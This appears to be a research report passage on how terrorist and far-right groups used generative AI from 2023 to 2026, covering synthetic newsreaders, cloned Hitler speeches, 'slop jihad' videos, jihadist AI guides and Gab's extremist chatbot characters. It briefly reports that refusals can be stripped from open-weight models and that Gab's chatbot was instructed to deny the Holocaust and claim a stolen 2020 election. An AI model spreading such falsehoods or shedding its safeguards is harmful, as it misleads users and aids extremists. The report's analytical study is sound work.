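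An archive's total grows even if extremists post at a constant rate. If analysts saved 2,500 new items every month, an archive that started from zero would hold 5,000 items after two months and 20,000 after eight. To show rising use, the organisation would have to search with the same effort every month and publish the number of items added each month.

The collection effort changed over time. Hadley told CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal published at the West Point military academy, that his engineers at Tech Against Terrorism had gradually built tools to archive and fingerprint material automatically. The organisation's *Mapping Far-Right Terrorist Propaganda Online* (2024) shows the number of far-right web addresses logged each month rising from under 100 in the first year to 343 in August 2023. Its analysts warn that this does not necessarily mean there was more such content online. They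 had widened the list of groups and attackers they covered, platforms had changed their moderation, and the count also depended on how the team divided its time between the far right and other extremists.

In the autumn of 2025, Tech Against Terrorism tested how much terrorist content it could find in a month. *Beyond 10,000 URLs* reports that the team passed that number using simple keyword searches and concluded that "there is no maximum". According to Tech Against Terrorism's *The Disruption Report* (2023), it had logged 2,736 URLs in the second quarter of 2023, or about 900 a month, down from an average of nearly 1,600 a month in 2022. The monthly count therefore fell by two fifths and then rose elevenfold, and it is much more likely that the rise came from people searching harder than from elevenfold growth in terrorist content.

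Extremists probably made more with AI in 2024 than in 2023, when some of the tools were only months old. Measuring the increase requires counting everything posted in a fixed set of channels, synthetic or not. Rita Gsenger and Annett Heft did something close to this for right-wing alternative networks in Germany, mainly on Telegram. According to the summary in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Attention Is All They Need*, they found that AI had generated fewer than 5 percent of the images. That doesn't suggest a flood of AI images, though the share among violent extremists could be higher, since these networks are broader and milder than the accelerationist channels Borgonovo followed. In September 2025, Wells (2025) was still trying to explain, in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, why terrorists had been so slow to adopt the technology.

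## Propaganda from the 2024 synthetic newsreaders to 2026

### Two news programmes with artificial presenters

The most widely reported use of AI in terrorist propaganda followed the Islamic State's attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, where gunmen killed about 140 people on 22 March 2024. Four days later, a supporter calling himself Hisad posted a 92-second video on a private server for the group's followers. In it, an AI-generated man in a helmet and fatigues reported the attack in Arabic, with an Al Jazeera-style ticker beneath him.

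According to The Washington Post's *These ISIS news anchors are AI fakes. Their propaganda is real* (2024), another supporter had proposed on 15 March, shortly before the attack, that "the brothers" use AI to make daily news videos. Hisad called his programme News Harvest and had released six episodes by mid-May.

Borgonovo (2024), in *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts*, worked out how Hisad made the broadcasts. One AI tool generated the presenter, another read a script aloud in Arabic, and a third moved the presenter's lips to match. The news came from official sources, mainly the Islamic State's news agency, Amaq, and its weekly newsletter, al-Naba. Hisad was either careless with pictures or short of them. He used some from as far back as 2017, illustrated a bulletin about Nigeria with a scene from Mozambique, and cropped out captions that would have exposed the mismatch.

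A second programme appeared in Afghanistan. On 17 May 2024 ISKP attacked tourists in Bamiyan province, killing three Spaniards and several Afghans. Within days, an outlet calling itself Khurasan TV announced ISKP's claim of responsibility in Pashto, again with an artificial presenter. Afghan Witness, a project that monitors events in Afghanistan, found at least eight videos, the last from 6 June. Afghan Witness' *ISKP* showed that several of the presenters were stock characters from Virbo, a commercial program that anyone can download free.

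Khurasan TV tried harder than Hisad to pass for real news. Thakkar and Speckhard noted in *Caliphate AI* that its scripts used "Daesh", the common Arabic name for the group, where official propaganda would have used "soldiers of the Caliphate", and left out the usual insults for Shia Muslims. Telegram had closed many pro-Islamic State channels after the Moscow attack, and supporters hoped that neutral wording would keep the new videos online.

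The evidence better supports the view that supporters made both News Harvest and Khurasan TV, although several accounts credit the Islamic State itself. VOA reported that the group had "formally" begun making AI bulletins. CREST, a British centre for security research, called News Harvest the group's media division, and Minniti's *Automated Recruitment* (2025) says ISKP released the Bamiyan video through official channels. Those who examined the videos most closely disagree. Borgonovo attributes News Harvest to a single user, and Thakkar and Speckhard attribute Khurasan TV to one supporter. Afghan Witness saw no public collaboration between Khurasan TV and ISKP's media foundation, al-Azaim, and found that propaganda channels hardly shared the videos. Minniti also seems to have confused the two programmes, since he illustrates the Moscow bulletin, which was in Arabic, with a still of Khurasan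 TV in Pashto. He also says the bulletin included fabricated speeches by Russian politicians, which Borgonovo's detailed description does not mention.

### Why the newsreaders did not catch on

Many followers liked News Harvest, and one asked for an English version. Others objected on religious grounds to showing a human face. Some also objected to the voice because the software was trained on recordings of unbelievers, who they believed should not recite the group's news. Hisad consulted a sheikh and blurred his presenter's face. The strictest critics still wanted no human figure at all and suggested showing the Islamic State's flag instead.

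Thakkar and Speckhard found no such complaints about Khurasan TV, although its presenters had visible faces and wore Western suits. Viewers instead complained that the gestures and sound were out of step with the speech, and the maker replied that these were "trial versions". A clip that reached TikTok drew mostly hostile comments from Taliban sympathisers, one of whom pointed out that the newsreader had no teeth.

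Afghan Witness predicted in 2024 that synthetic newsreaders would be a passing trend among younger supporters. In September 2025, Wells confirmed that they had not become an established method. Religious objections can't fully explain this, because Khurasan TV didn't face them and still stopped within about three weeks. Afghan Witness suspected that moderators had removed Khurasan TV's channel.

Supporters probably also already had simpler ways than synthetic newsreaders to disguise propaganda as independent news. *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which tracks extremism, describes an outlet that passes off official Islamic State bulletins as independent journalism using only a bland name and copied text. Its Telegram channel had more than 286,000 subscribers, though many may have joined when the channel was about the life of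 a married Muslim couple, before the outlet took it over. In early 2024 another pro-Islamic State outlet made eight newscasts under fake CNN and Al Jazeera branding, according to ISD's *Pro-Islamic State outlet using CNN and Al Jazeera branding to boost reach*.

Artificial presenters have remained in use. CREST mentions a March 2025 video in which a pro-Islamic State account used a digital avatar to give bomb-making instructions, and Ayad still lists newscasts among supporters' AI experiments in 2026.

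### Translation and subtitles

Translation is probably more useful to a movement with followers on several continents, though it is harder to detect. The only evidence for the 2023 case of AI translation was one supporter's word. A better-documented example dates from 6 May 2025, when someone posted a subtitled video in TechHaven, the main chat room on the server where Hisad had launched News Harvest. In the original, a narrator read an al-Naba editorial in Arabic. *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025) reports that the maker used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to turn the speech into English text, and said so in the accompanying comment. Whisper is an open-weight model, so the maker could have run it without OpenAI's knowledge.

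More than 10,800 people used TechHaven, and one supporter there praised the translation that day. The case shows that the method works. Bolpagni thinks wider use would help the group reach English speakers, which is plausible. But he also observed that platforms remove the group's English material more often than its Arabic material, so translating a video into English may bring it more readers but also make it more likely to be removed.

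Moderation is weakest in languages that platforms neglect, and Whisper also handles less common languages poorly. Ayad found that Bengali-language accounts got the most engagement on Facebook, and that Kurdish accounts on TikTok seemed to survive because of their language. One Telegram channel posted more than 389 old Islamic State videos with Bengali subtitles between December 2025 and February 2026. AI could make subtitling on that scale much quicker, but Ayad doesn't attribute the subtitles to it, and volunteer groups such as the one he calls the Knights of Translation also do this work. Klepper (2025) reports in *Making nightmares into reality* that researchers at SITE Intelligence Group, a company that tracks extremists, say the Islamic State has used AI to translate messages quickly into several languages. The researchers are well placed to know, but it is unclear how much translation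 their claim covers.

### Cloned voices

Neo-Nazis found a much larger audience for synthetic speech. Since January 2024 they have used commercial voice-cloning services, most notably ElevenLabs, to produce English versions of Adolf Hitler's speeches in a voice close to his own. Daria Alexe, writing for GNET, cites a September 2024 ISD count of more than 50 million views for these videos. One on X, which combines real wartime footage with a 1935 speech, had nearly eight million. Many clips avoid swastikas and show only a silhouette, set to popular music, which makes them hard for automated filters to catch.

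These speeches come closer than any other AI propaganda to giving extremists something new. English speakers could already read Hitler in translation, but hearing him speak English with the original rhythm is a different experience, and the clips work even though everyone knows the voice is artificial. Alexe found comments under the clips calling Hitler a prophet or saying he was right. It's hard to tell from such comments whether the videos changed anyone's mind, because people who already admired Hitler had the most reason to write them.

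In December 2025, the Counter Extremism Project's *Cloned Voices Fuel a New Wave of Digital Extremism* (2025) reported on an AI audiobook of *Siege*, a book that violent neo-Nazis revere. The person who released it had released similar AI recordings before.

Islamic State supporters have also used AI to recreate the group's leaders, including dead ones. SITE's researchers told Klepper of deepfake recordings in which leaders recite scripture, and Ayad described to 404 Media a video in which the late leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi delivers speeches in a meadow full of flowers. The movement has less to gain from such imitations than the neo-Nazis do, because it has many genuine recordings in a language that many followers understand. The most popular video on one Instagram account that Ayad studied used old audio of two dead ideologues and got 77,600 views.

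### Songs, and the posters after Southport

Extremist movements have long used music to draw people in. Services such as Suno and Udio can generate a complete song, including vocals, from a written request, and *Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) argues that they let extremists create and spread hateful music with unprecedented ease. Some of these songs have spread well beyond extremist circles. ArtsHub's *How AI music has become a common fixture of far-right hate* reports that an AI-generated song telling migrants to leave went viral during the 2024 French elections, and that people paired it with dances and footage of far-right rallies.

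On 29 July 2024 an attacker stabbed three children to death in the English town of Southport. Less than three hours later, an X account called Europe Invasion posted an AI-generated picture of bearded men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one of them waving a knife, behind a crying child in a union flag T-shirt. Quinn and Milmo (2024), in *Far right How bots and AI are fuelling resurgence*, reported that the picture was viewed 900,000 times within days. Social media accounts falsely claimed that the attacker was a Muslim who had recently arrived by boat, and crowds attacked a mosque in the town and later hotels housing refugees.

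A Facebook group used an AI picture of a large crowd to advertise a rally in Middlesbrough. Someone used the AI music generator Suno to make a song called "Southport Saga", in which an artificial singer urged listeners to "hunt them down somehow". CREST also reports that Tech Against Terrorism traced a TikTok account that had posted nothing before the Southport stabbing. The account's AI-generated protest posters quickly reached 57,000 views, which Tech Against Terrorism linked to networks of bots.

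VOX-Pol repeated a suggestion from The Guardian that AI songs in Facebook groups may have contributed to the riots. The timing fits, but the songs were not the main cause. *From Disinformation to Violence*, a paper on the riots, attributes the first attacks to false claims about the attacker's identity, which can be made and spread without AI. The figure of 57,000 views is also weaker evidence than it looks. If bots spread the posters, an unknown share of the views may not have been human, and CREST gives no evidence that any rioter had seen them. But the low number doesn't show that the posters had no effect, because a poster with a time and place on it can matter with far fewer viewers than a picture meant to make people angry.

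AI imagery has since supported anti-immigration campaigns in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. Wells considers AI propaganda more widespread on the violent far right than among jihadists, but he cites an analysis that found AI content in only about 2 percent of X posts by British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025.

### "Slop jihad"

"Slop" is the common term for low-quality AI content that people mass-produce with little effort, usually to attract clicks. ISD's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'*, published on 8 September 2026, names the jihadist version "slop jihad". GNET lists several video generators that let users make a limited number of clips for free.

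The researchers spent six months searching TikTok for the names of ideologues and attackers and for related hashtags, and watching what the app recommended. They collected 150 videos from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total, or about 36,000 per video. The same searches found little on Instagram and Facebook. After the researchers had watched five such videos, TikTok began recommending more, even though they had not searched again or liked or followed anything. On 2 September, 42 of the accounts were still active, but all had gone by the day of publication.

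The videos adapt popular AI templates. During the 2026 football World Cup, people used a template to place themselves in the stands of a stadium, and the makers of slop jihad used it to place terrorists there. One clip got 187,000 views. Another template was used to show attackers dancing, including the Crocus City Hall gunmen, who danced over the number of people they had killed. The most popular character was Zahran Hashim, who led the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, in which 269 people died. In these videos he plays the piano, works as a DJ and wishes Christians a happy Lent. Some clips are crueller, such as a mock advertisement for potato chips featuring a young man who begged for his life before Islamic State supporters killed him. SpongeBob, whose cloned voice had sung for jihad in early 2024, reappeared as a fighter in the desert.

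ISD sorted the makers into three groups. "Purists" support the Islamic State, al-Qaeda or a similar group, and try to bring official propaganda to new viewers, for instance by turning it into anime. One account posted 25 such conversions between June and August 2026 and got more than 137,000 views. The anime versions appear to evade moderation, though ISD could not establish why. Members of "Total Christian Death" belong to an online fandom of mass killers and celebrate attacks on Christians, often as revenge for the Christchurch murders. "Shitposters" want attention and will mock any victim to get it. All three groups share one another's videos, so the 5.4 million views do not measure the Islamic State's audience. ISD concluded that most of this community shares an enthusiasm for violence and is less interested in doctrine.

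The organisations have little control over this propaganda. In February 2025, CTC Sentinel reported that a younger generation was producing unsanctioned content in the Islamic State's name as older propagandists died or went to prison. ISD notes that some jihadist groups have called the use of AI an obligation and asked supporters to use it responsibly, but that the young people making this content have ignored their guidance entirely.

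It is less clear how older supporters regard the videos, because ISD records no reaction from them or from official media to the slop itself. ISD did find that the 107 or so established supporter outlets have mostly kept to the design standards of official propaganda, which suggests a difference in taste. Believers who wanted Hisad's newsreader to have no face would presumably dislike a dancing gunman even more. They might still tolerate the purists' anime, since it carries the group's own bulletins to people who would never read al-Naba.

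### Automated accounts

The Islamic State's online network already uses automation, but the documented uses are simple. Ayad found Telegram channels where bots distribute finished official news bulletins in English, Arabic, Kurdish and French, which does not require generative AI. To flood the comment sections of news organisations or governments, supporters recruit volunteers into "battalions", each assigned to a particular platform.

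Minniti goes much further, writing that AI refines ISKP's propaganda by profiling users and tailoring messages to them. His only evidence that the Islamic State customises propaganda this way is a guide to using generative AI securely that it published in 2023, which shows interest in the tools but not that the group profiles users. Tech Against Terrorism has warned that AI agents could run large numbers of extremist accounts. That would be a real change from forwarding bulletins, but as of early 2026 Ayad's study contained no case of it.

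### Has it made a difference?

Forecasters had expected AI to cause a significant surge in extremist material online, help propaganda reach new kinds of people more effectively, and produce material that resonated more with its audience. In September 2025 Wells found little evidence of any of these effects. His strongest argument is that if artificial newsreaders had worked well, ISKP's supporters would have kept making them and others would have copied them. Organised criminals took up AI quickly for fraud, and many of the tools are free and easy to use, so a lack of money or skill doesn't explain the difference. Wells suspects that many terrorists find their existing methods good enough. In July 2025 Hadley said that Tech Against Terrorism's early judgement, that AI would mostly speed up existing work, was proving correct (quoted in ADF, 2026).

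Later evidence points to growth in some places. CyberWell, a group that monitors online antisemitism, collected about 300 AI-generated antisemitic posts from large platforms between January 2025 and February 2026. Ynet's *AI videos and memes turn antisemitism into viral content for kids* puts their total views at more than 30 million, and Rosen reports that 98.4 percent of them appeared from June 2025 onwards. The dates may partly reflect when and how the monitors searched, but video generators also improved a great deal in 2025, so a real increase is likely. The posts came from all kinds of people, though, so the increase covers much more than propaganda by violent extremists.

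Ayad also found that individual pro-Islamic State influencers were getting more engagement than in ISD's earlier research. He could not say whether weaker moderation, the platforms' mechanics or supporters' tactics were responsible, though he told 404 Media that platforms had cut their trust and safety teams. AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because much of the popular material was old. One Bengali-language Facebook account got 359,000 views in a month from eight excerpts of official videos, about 45,000 each. An Instagram account's 90 videos averaged fewer than 8,000 views. The slop jihad videos averaged 36,000. ISD gathered these videos in different ways and at different times, so the figures are evidence only that supporters can get large audiences with or without AI.

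Views are a poor measure of recruitment because they can come from researchers, bots, people appalled by the video, or one person watching it ten times. Someone who makes ten times as many videos may also be spreading the same viewers across them.

*Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* (Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues, 2026) calls AI a "force multiplier" for propaganda and cites research in which exposure to material that justifies violence closely predicts whether someone adopts extreme beliefs. On that reasoning, more material would mean more exposure and more radicalised people. But people already drawn to extremism look for such material, so exposure can predict extreme beliefs without causing them. Cosgrove and colleagues acknowledge that moving from belief to violence often takes encouragement from another person, which a TikTok video of a dancing bomber does not provide.

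Even a tiny effect could matter. Aaron Zelin, a scholar of jihadism, told The Washington Post that if you throw enough spaghetti at a wall, some of it will stick. If one view in a million led somebody to join a movement, the slop jihad videos would have produced five recruits, too few for a study of propaganda to detect but enough to worry the police. The videos' lack of doctrine is not reassuring either. ISD cites a United Nations monitoring team that found some evidence that ideology matters less to younger potential recruits, and that violence itself can be the attraction.

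Evidence of recruitment would have to come from the recruits, through interviews or phones seized by police, and show which items they had watched before they committed to the cause. Cosgrove and colleagues list several recent American attacks and plots by men who had followed Islamic State media beforehand, but do not identify any of the material those men had seen as AI-made.

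## What jihadist media told followers about AI, 2023 to 2026

While supporters were using AI to make newsreaders and clone voices, some jihadist outlets were advising followers on how to use it. Nearly all of this advice came from supporter media. The main exception was ISKP's English-language magazine, whose editors announced in June 2025 that learning to use AI was a religious duty but soon withdrew the ruling.

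### A privacy guide and a workshop

The guide to using ChatGPT anonymously that Tech Against Terrorism noticed in 2023 came from the Qimam Electronic Foundation (QEF), an outlet that gives Islamic State supporters technical and security advice. *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) dates the guide to 17 August 2023. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (Broekaert and Clarke, 2026), a study of the Islamic State's attitude to AI, describes it as a set of basic security tips. QEF offered no opinion on whether Islam permits the technology, and Broekaert and Clarke think such a ruling would not have suited an outlet like QEF.

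Accounts differ on whether QEF speaks for the Islamic State. ActiveFence's *AI Through the Lens of ISIS*, a blog post by a company that sells online-safety services, calls it one of the group's most prominent media arms. Broekaert and Clarke call it unofficial. Bolpagni's *Islamic State Information Technology* (2025) agrees, and adds that supporters don't treat it as an authority. When QEF criticised a messaging app in July 2025, many supporters doubted QEF's reliability. An official Islamic State website later carried a more favourable review of the app by another supporter outlet. Bolpagni suggests the organisation did this to make its own position clear.

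The Islamic Media Cooperation Council announced an AI workshop on 9 February 2024. Al-Qaeda sympathisers had launched the council in September 2023 to improve the quality of jihadist media, according to Elnaggar's *AI-powered terrorism*. The workshop's stated aim was "developing skills in using artificial intelligence software in media work in particular", according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Within a week, the council and a partner released a 50-page Arabic guide to chatbots. Sara Harmouch, a counter-terrorism researcher at George Washington University, identifies the guide's publisher as the al-Qaeda-linked al-Malahem Electronic Army in a 2026 article republished by Asia Times.

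The guide contained only public information. MEMRI's *Pro-Al-Qaeda Media Group Publishes Arabic Translation Of Online Guides To AI Chatbots* reports that the guide's first page describes it as a translation of four English articles from the internet. Some of the material came from LinkedIn, and a follower would have learned roughly what an office worker could learn there. The publisher had earlier translated guides to antivirus software and messaging apps.

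The announcement is documented, but it is less certain that the workshop took place. Elnaggar writes that the council held it, but relies on the announcement for its purpose. ODNI's *Violent Extremists Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a leaflet for American first responders from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, says that the group "launched" it. In late 2025, Klepper reported that members of Congress were told at a hearing that both al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had run such workshops.

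QEF returned to the subject on 15 April 2025 with *A Guide to AI Tools and Their Dangers*, in English and Arabic. Kozlowskyj reports that the guide expressed deep concern about privacy and the data that AI companies collect. By September, according to ActiveFence, QEF had published several more articles, some of them in Bengali, and had endorsed a particular AI product. ActiveFence concludes that AI was becoming part of the Islamic State's strategy, but QEF is unofficial, so the articles support only the narrower conclusion that one supporter outlet had become keener on AI.

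### A religious duty, withdrawn

*Voice of Khorasan* has more standing, because its publisher, al-Azaim, is ISKP's central media unit. The magazine had included a bulletin on online security, "Light of Darkness", since July 2023, and the one in the June 2025 issue dealt with AI. At 17 pages, it was the longest of the seven published by then and the first that the editors had put at the front of the magazine (Nunez-Guerra, 2025, *Light of Darkness*). The whole issue was 56 pages long (Ingram, 2026, *Voice of Khurasan*), so AI took up nearly a third of it.

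The bulletin called AI *fard al-ayn*, a duty that every Muslim must fulfil personally. Harmouch points out that jihadist ideologues often use the same category for the duty to fight when Muslims come under attack. The bulletin began with people killed by AI-guided Israeli weapons in Gaza, moved on to what the Quran says about information from suspect sources, and concluded that Muslims should use AI responsibly, meaning that they should protect themselves and others from harm, counter misinformation and not depend too heavily on automation.

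Nunez-Guerra reports that jihadist media outlets also recommended AI for translating, writing persuasive messages and analysing what opponents say. They compared four chatbots by how each handles users' data and preferred one that promises not to collect identifying information. They advised against using Microsoft's Bing chatbot or DeepSeek for anything sensitive, because they could not tell what the companies did with the data.

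Not long afterwards, al-Azaim said in a short statement that it had called AI *fard al-ayn*, an obligation, by mistake. Some researchers attribute the retraction to ridicule from other jihadist groups. Al-Azaim left the rest of the article in place, including its advice on how to use AI.

The next widely known appeal came in November 2025 from an anonymous individual on a pro-Islamic State website, who wrote in English urging fellow supporters to make AI part of their operations and praised it for being easy to use. According to Klepper, the user mentioned that intelligence agencies were worried about AI-assisted recruitment and told readers to "make their nightmares into reality". Fortune ran Klepper's report with a version of the phrase in its headline, which probably brought the post far more readers than the website had.

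The next issue of *Voice of Khorasan* did not appear until 31 January 2026, and it included another AI bulletin. Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* lists the recommended uses as summarising articles, creating educational campaigns, administrative work, coding, translation and tutoring. The author warned readers that chatbots make mistakes and told them not to share personal or sensitive information, because whatever they typed could eventually become public. Broekaert and Clarke found the advice banal. One suggestion was to ask a chatbot for ideas for a business that complies with Islamic law, such as a modest fashion label. The same issue contained a gory memoir of the battle of Mosul. Broekaert and Clarke found nothing in either bulletin about using AI to plan or carry out attacks, and judged that the writers had only a shallow understanding of the technology.

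### Surveillance, false answers and religious authority

All the Islamic State-linked guides from 2023 onwards show a fear of surveillance, which is well founded because, as CSIS observes, a small mistake can expose a whole network. The June 2025 bulletin dealt mainly with chatbots that run on companies' computers, so its readers still had to trust a company. By April 2026 some supporters in an Islamic State chat room were recommending models that run on a person's own computer, because a company "may report you to the feds". Nunez-Guerra thinks ISKP published so little about AI partly because it distrusted outside systems and partly because its propagandists believed their existing tools were good enough.

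Jihadists worry most about false answers on religion. On channels linked to al-Qaeda, followers debated whether to use AI for religious research, and some argued that relying on it showed ignorance and weak religious knowledge. More accurate models would not remove this objection, because it concerns the user's own learning. Harmouch also reports that al-Qaeda-linked militants feared deepfakes might be used to infiltrate or manipulate their online discussions, which they have obvious reason to fear, since members know their leaders only through recordings.

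Baele and Brace had anticipated some of these problems in 2024, when they described two hazards for extremists who use synthetic material. The first is the "legitimacy hazard", in which a group or preacher that secretly relies on AI for ideological writing may lose its authority if people find out. The second is "authenticity depletion", in which a movement publishes so much synthetic material that people come to see it as hollow, even if it has never hidden its use of AI. They expected groups such as the Islamic State to keep human authors for doctrine and poetry, and to use AI for less important output such as magazines and supporters' social media. They also expected a group that was losing ground to take more risks.

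ISKP's conduct is consistent with this. English is a peripheral language for the group, according to Ingram, so it risked relatively little by experimenting in *Voice of Khorasan*. Its media operation was also in serious trouble. Authorities had broken up parts of its translation and distribution network in 2024 and arrested a senior propagandist, Sultan Aziz Azam, in May 2025. The June issue was the only one al-Azaim released in the last nine months of 2025. But one magazine is not enough to show that pressure made ISKP bolder about AI, since interest in the technology was growing everywhere that year.

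ISKP may also have risked its legitimacy by using AI to write part of the June bulletin. Broekaert and Clarke ran a passage that calls AI "your shield and compass" through a detection program, which rated it as entirely machine-written. Such programs make mistakes, but if this one was right, ISKP's editors used a chatbot to help them argue for a religious duty to use chatbots. However, the ridicule from rivals that reportedly led to the retraction seems to have been about the ruling itself, which a human could have written just as easily. Leaders can therefore damage their authority by issuing rulings on AI as well as by secretly using it.

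Authenticity depletion is harder to observe, because people who lose interest in a movement rarely announce it. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Criezis's study, in which some followers complained that AI pictures of masked fighters had become repetitive. But they were still looking at the pictures, so they had not lost interest altogether.

### Do al-Qaeda and the Islamic State think about AI differently?

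Harmouch argues that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda use AI for many of the same practical purposes but understand it differently. The Islamic State built its project around a caliphate that it had to hold and display at the same time, so it rewards anyone who can produce a visible effect today, and its circle treats AI as a tool to master now. Al-Qaeda bet that endurance would defeat better technology in a war lasting generations, so some in its circle also ask whether AI changes the nature of war.

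On the Islamic State, Harmouch relies mainly on the June 2025 issue of *Voice of Khorasan* and on supporters' experiments with AI. Her clearest evidence on al-Qaeda comes from the Anaziat Foundation, a supporter outlet. In 2025 it devoted six consecutive instalments of a series called "Jurisprudence of War" to Arabic translations of Western writing on strategy. One text covered AI and the future of war, another covered whether strategists should take the philosophy of AI seriously, and two formed a debate over whether AI could change the nature of war. The series then turned to criticism of cyberwar and of the belief that superior technology decides conflicts. Harmouch argues that the choice of texts reflects al-Qaeda's long-standing assumptions, and she does not read the series as a verdict against AI.

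This is a reasonable inference about Anaziat's editors but a weak one about al-Qaeda, because Western authors wrote the texts and a supporter outlet chose them. The series therefore represents al-Qaeda no more than QEF's guides represent the Islamic State. The comparison is also between different kinds of publication, since security bulletins normally give practical advice and series on the theory of war normally discuss what war is.

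The difference is smaller between similar publications. The al-Malahem guide was at least as practical as QEF's first guide. Al-Qaeda's supporters announced their workshop sixteen months before ISKP published its first official advice, which does not suggest that they were more patient. Harmouch herself mentions a July 2025 United Nations report that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, used AI to translate its messages into several languages. ISKP's June bulletin also discussed AI's importance for weapons, economies and geopolitics.

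Harmouch's contrast matches the two movements' general reputations, and Hall had also expected al-Qaeda to be wary of AI propaganda. A better test would compare what the leaders of each movement have written about AI and war. Until someone makes that comparison, the evidence shows only that one pro-al-Qaeda outlet took an interest in strategic questions about AI.

### Whether anyone followed the advice

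A guide is evidence of what its author wanted followers to do. To show that someone acted on it, investigators would need something like a seized phone containing both the guide and chat records that match its recommendations, or testimony from a person who used it.

The connection is harder to establish because supporters were using AI before most of the advice existed. Broekaert and Clarke describe this as the Islamic State's usual pattern with new technology, in which supporters and fighters experiment first and official media approve the results later. Supporters were sharing AI-generated images in 2023, two years before ISKP's first bulletin on the subject. The maker of the subtitled al-Naba video posted it on the movement's chat server in May 2025, three weeks after QEF's second guide appeared there, but the timing could easily be a coincidence.

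Supporters also learn from one another without a guide. Thakkar, one of the researchers who studied Khurasan TV, saw Arabic-speaking supporters on Telegram recommending image-generating bots to beginners as quick and easy, according to Middle East Forum's *IS Turns to Artificial Intelligence for Advanced Propaganda Amid Territorial Defeats*. Such tips probably reach more people than a 17-page bulletin in English.

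There is some evidence of followers doing the opposite of what the guides recommended. The Counter Extremism Project reports that in January 2026 a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room asked an AI platform about using explosives to destroy Trump Tower. By then, QEF had been telling supporters to be careful with chatbots for more than two years. The strongest claims that an organisation taught its members to use AI, and that they then used it, concern in-person training of commanders in Nigeria. These claims come from former fighters who say they had first-hand knowledge of it.

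## Models that extremists built or altered, 2022 to 2026

Former Boko Haram members say the group used commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Extremists who wanted their own AI have mostly written a character for a model someone else had trained. A few claim to have altered a model themselves, and anyone can now download one that someone else has already altered to remove its refusals. Nobody has shown that a terrorist organisation has trained a model.

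### What each option costs

The table lists the five main ways to get an AI to serve an extremist purpose, from cheapest to most expensive, with rough costs.

| Option | Money | Skill | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream chatbot | Nothing, or a monthly subscription | Typing a question | None |
| Persona on someone else's model | Little, or the cost of a website if the maker wants a public one | Writing instructions in plain language | A page or so of instructions |
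| Downloaded open-weight model | A laptop for a small model, a costly server for the largest | Installing software | None |
| Retrained open-weight model | From a few dollars to a few hundred for a modest job | Some technical knowledge | Examples of the writing or behaviour the maker wants |
| Model trained from scratch | Millions of dollars for one that could rival the public chatbots | A team of specialist engineers | A large part of the public internet |

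A persona is a set of instructions given to a model before the user's first question. It sets the model's identity, speaking style and beliefs. It doesn't change the weights, so the model may still refuse some requests, and the company that runs the model can disable the persona.

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, that company is no longer involved. Hadley (2026) writes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the largest models, such as the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, are too big to run on home hardware. He regards this as only a logistical obstacle, because somebody with enough computers could run such a model as an online service for others. Users of that service would again be trusting a stranger with their questions.

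Retraining changes a model's weights. It can teach the model a style or a set of opinions, and it can weaken or remove refusals. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice. He said that removing refusals used to require a senior specialist, but now anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can do it. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, but only one person has to do the work, since everyone else can download the result.

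Training a model from scratch takes far more work and resources than altering an existing one. A hobbyist can train a very small model cheaply, but it would be worse than a free chatbot at anything a propagandist might use it for.

### Gab's characters and other Hitlers

The far right believes that AI companies suppress the truth, which has given it a motive for building models that jihadists mostly lack. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people it talked to, and within hours it was posting slurs and Holocaust denial. GNET explained in January 2024 that this led far-right users to coin "Tay's Law", which holds that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist. If they were right, removing a model's restrictions would be enough to make it racist.

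The first well-known retrained model of this sort came from someone outside the movement, Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning. In 2022 he retrained an open-weight model on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board and let it post there. Kilcher was not trying to spread the board's ideas, but his experiment showed how little was needed to make a model talk like the board.

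By June 2023, some 4chan users were making their own chatbot characters. GNET reproduced posts in which they said they had altered LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, and the chatbot site Character.AI to produce "Trinity", a demeaning caricature of a Black woman. On Character.AI they could only have written a persona, because users there can't change the model's weights. One anonymous poster said he was working on adding a dialect to the model, which might have involved retraining LLaMA. If so, it would be an early example of a text model modified in far-right circles, but his post is the only evidence.

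Gab is a social network popular with the far right, and the man who murdered eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 had used it. In January 2024 its founder, Andrew Torba, launched a separate chatbot site. Within about a month the site offered 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, according to Gilbert's Wired article *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*. Gab labelled some characters as parody, but not Hitler or Trump. Blue Square Alliance, an American campaign against antisemitism, later put the number at more than 100.

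Gilbert's best evidence came from the default character, Arya. When prompted, it listed its instructions, which included opposing vaccines and believing that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated. It also told users that Trump had won the 2020 election. In a copy of the article on downes.ca, Paweł Sawicki of the Auschwitz Memorial said Gab was contributing to the spread of Holocaust denial.

These instructions would work with almost any chat model, so they don't show which one Gab was using. They suggest that Gab had not trained its own model to express these views, since a model trained that way would probably not need the instructions. The Jerusalem Post published an analysis by an advocacy group's research centre that describes Gab AI as "trained to deny the Holocaust". That may be a loose way of saying "instructed", but the difference matters because almost anyone can write instructions.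 Gab's instructions also count against Tay's Law, because Gab had to tell its chatbot to doubt the Holocaust even on a site built to escape the usual safeguards.

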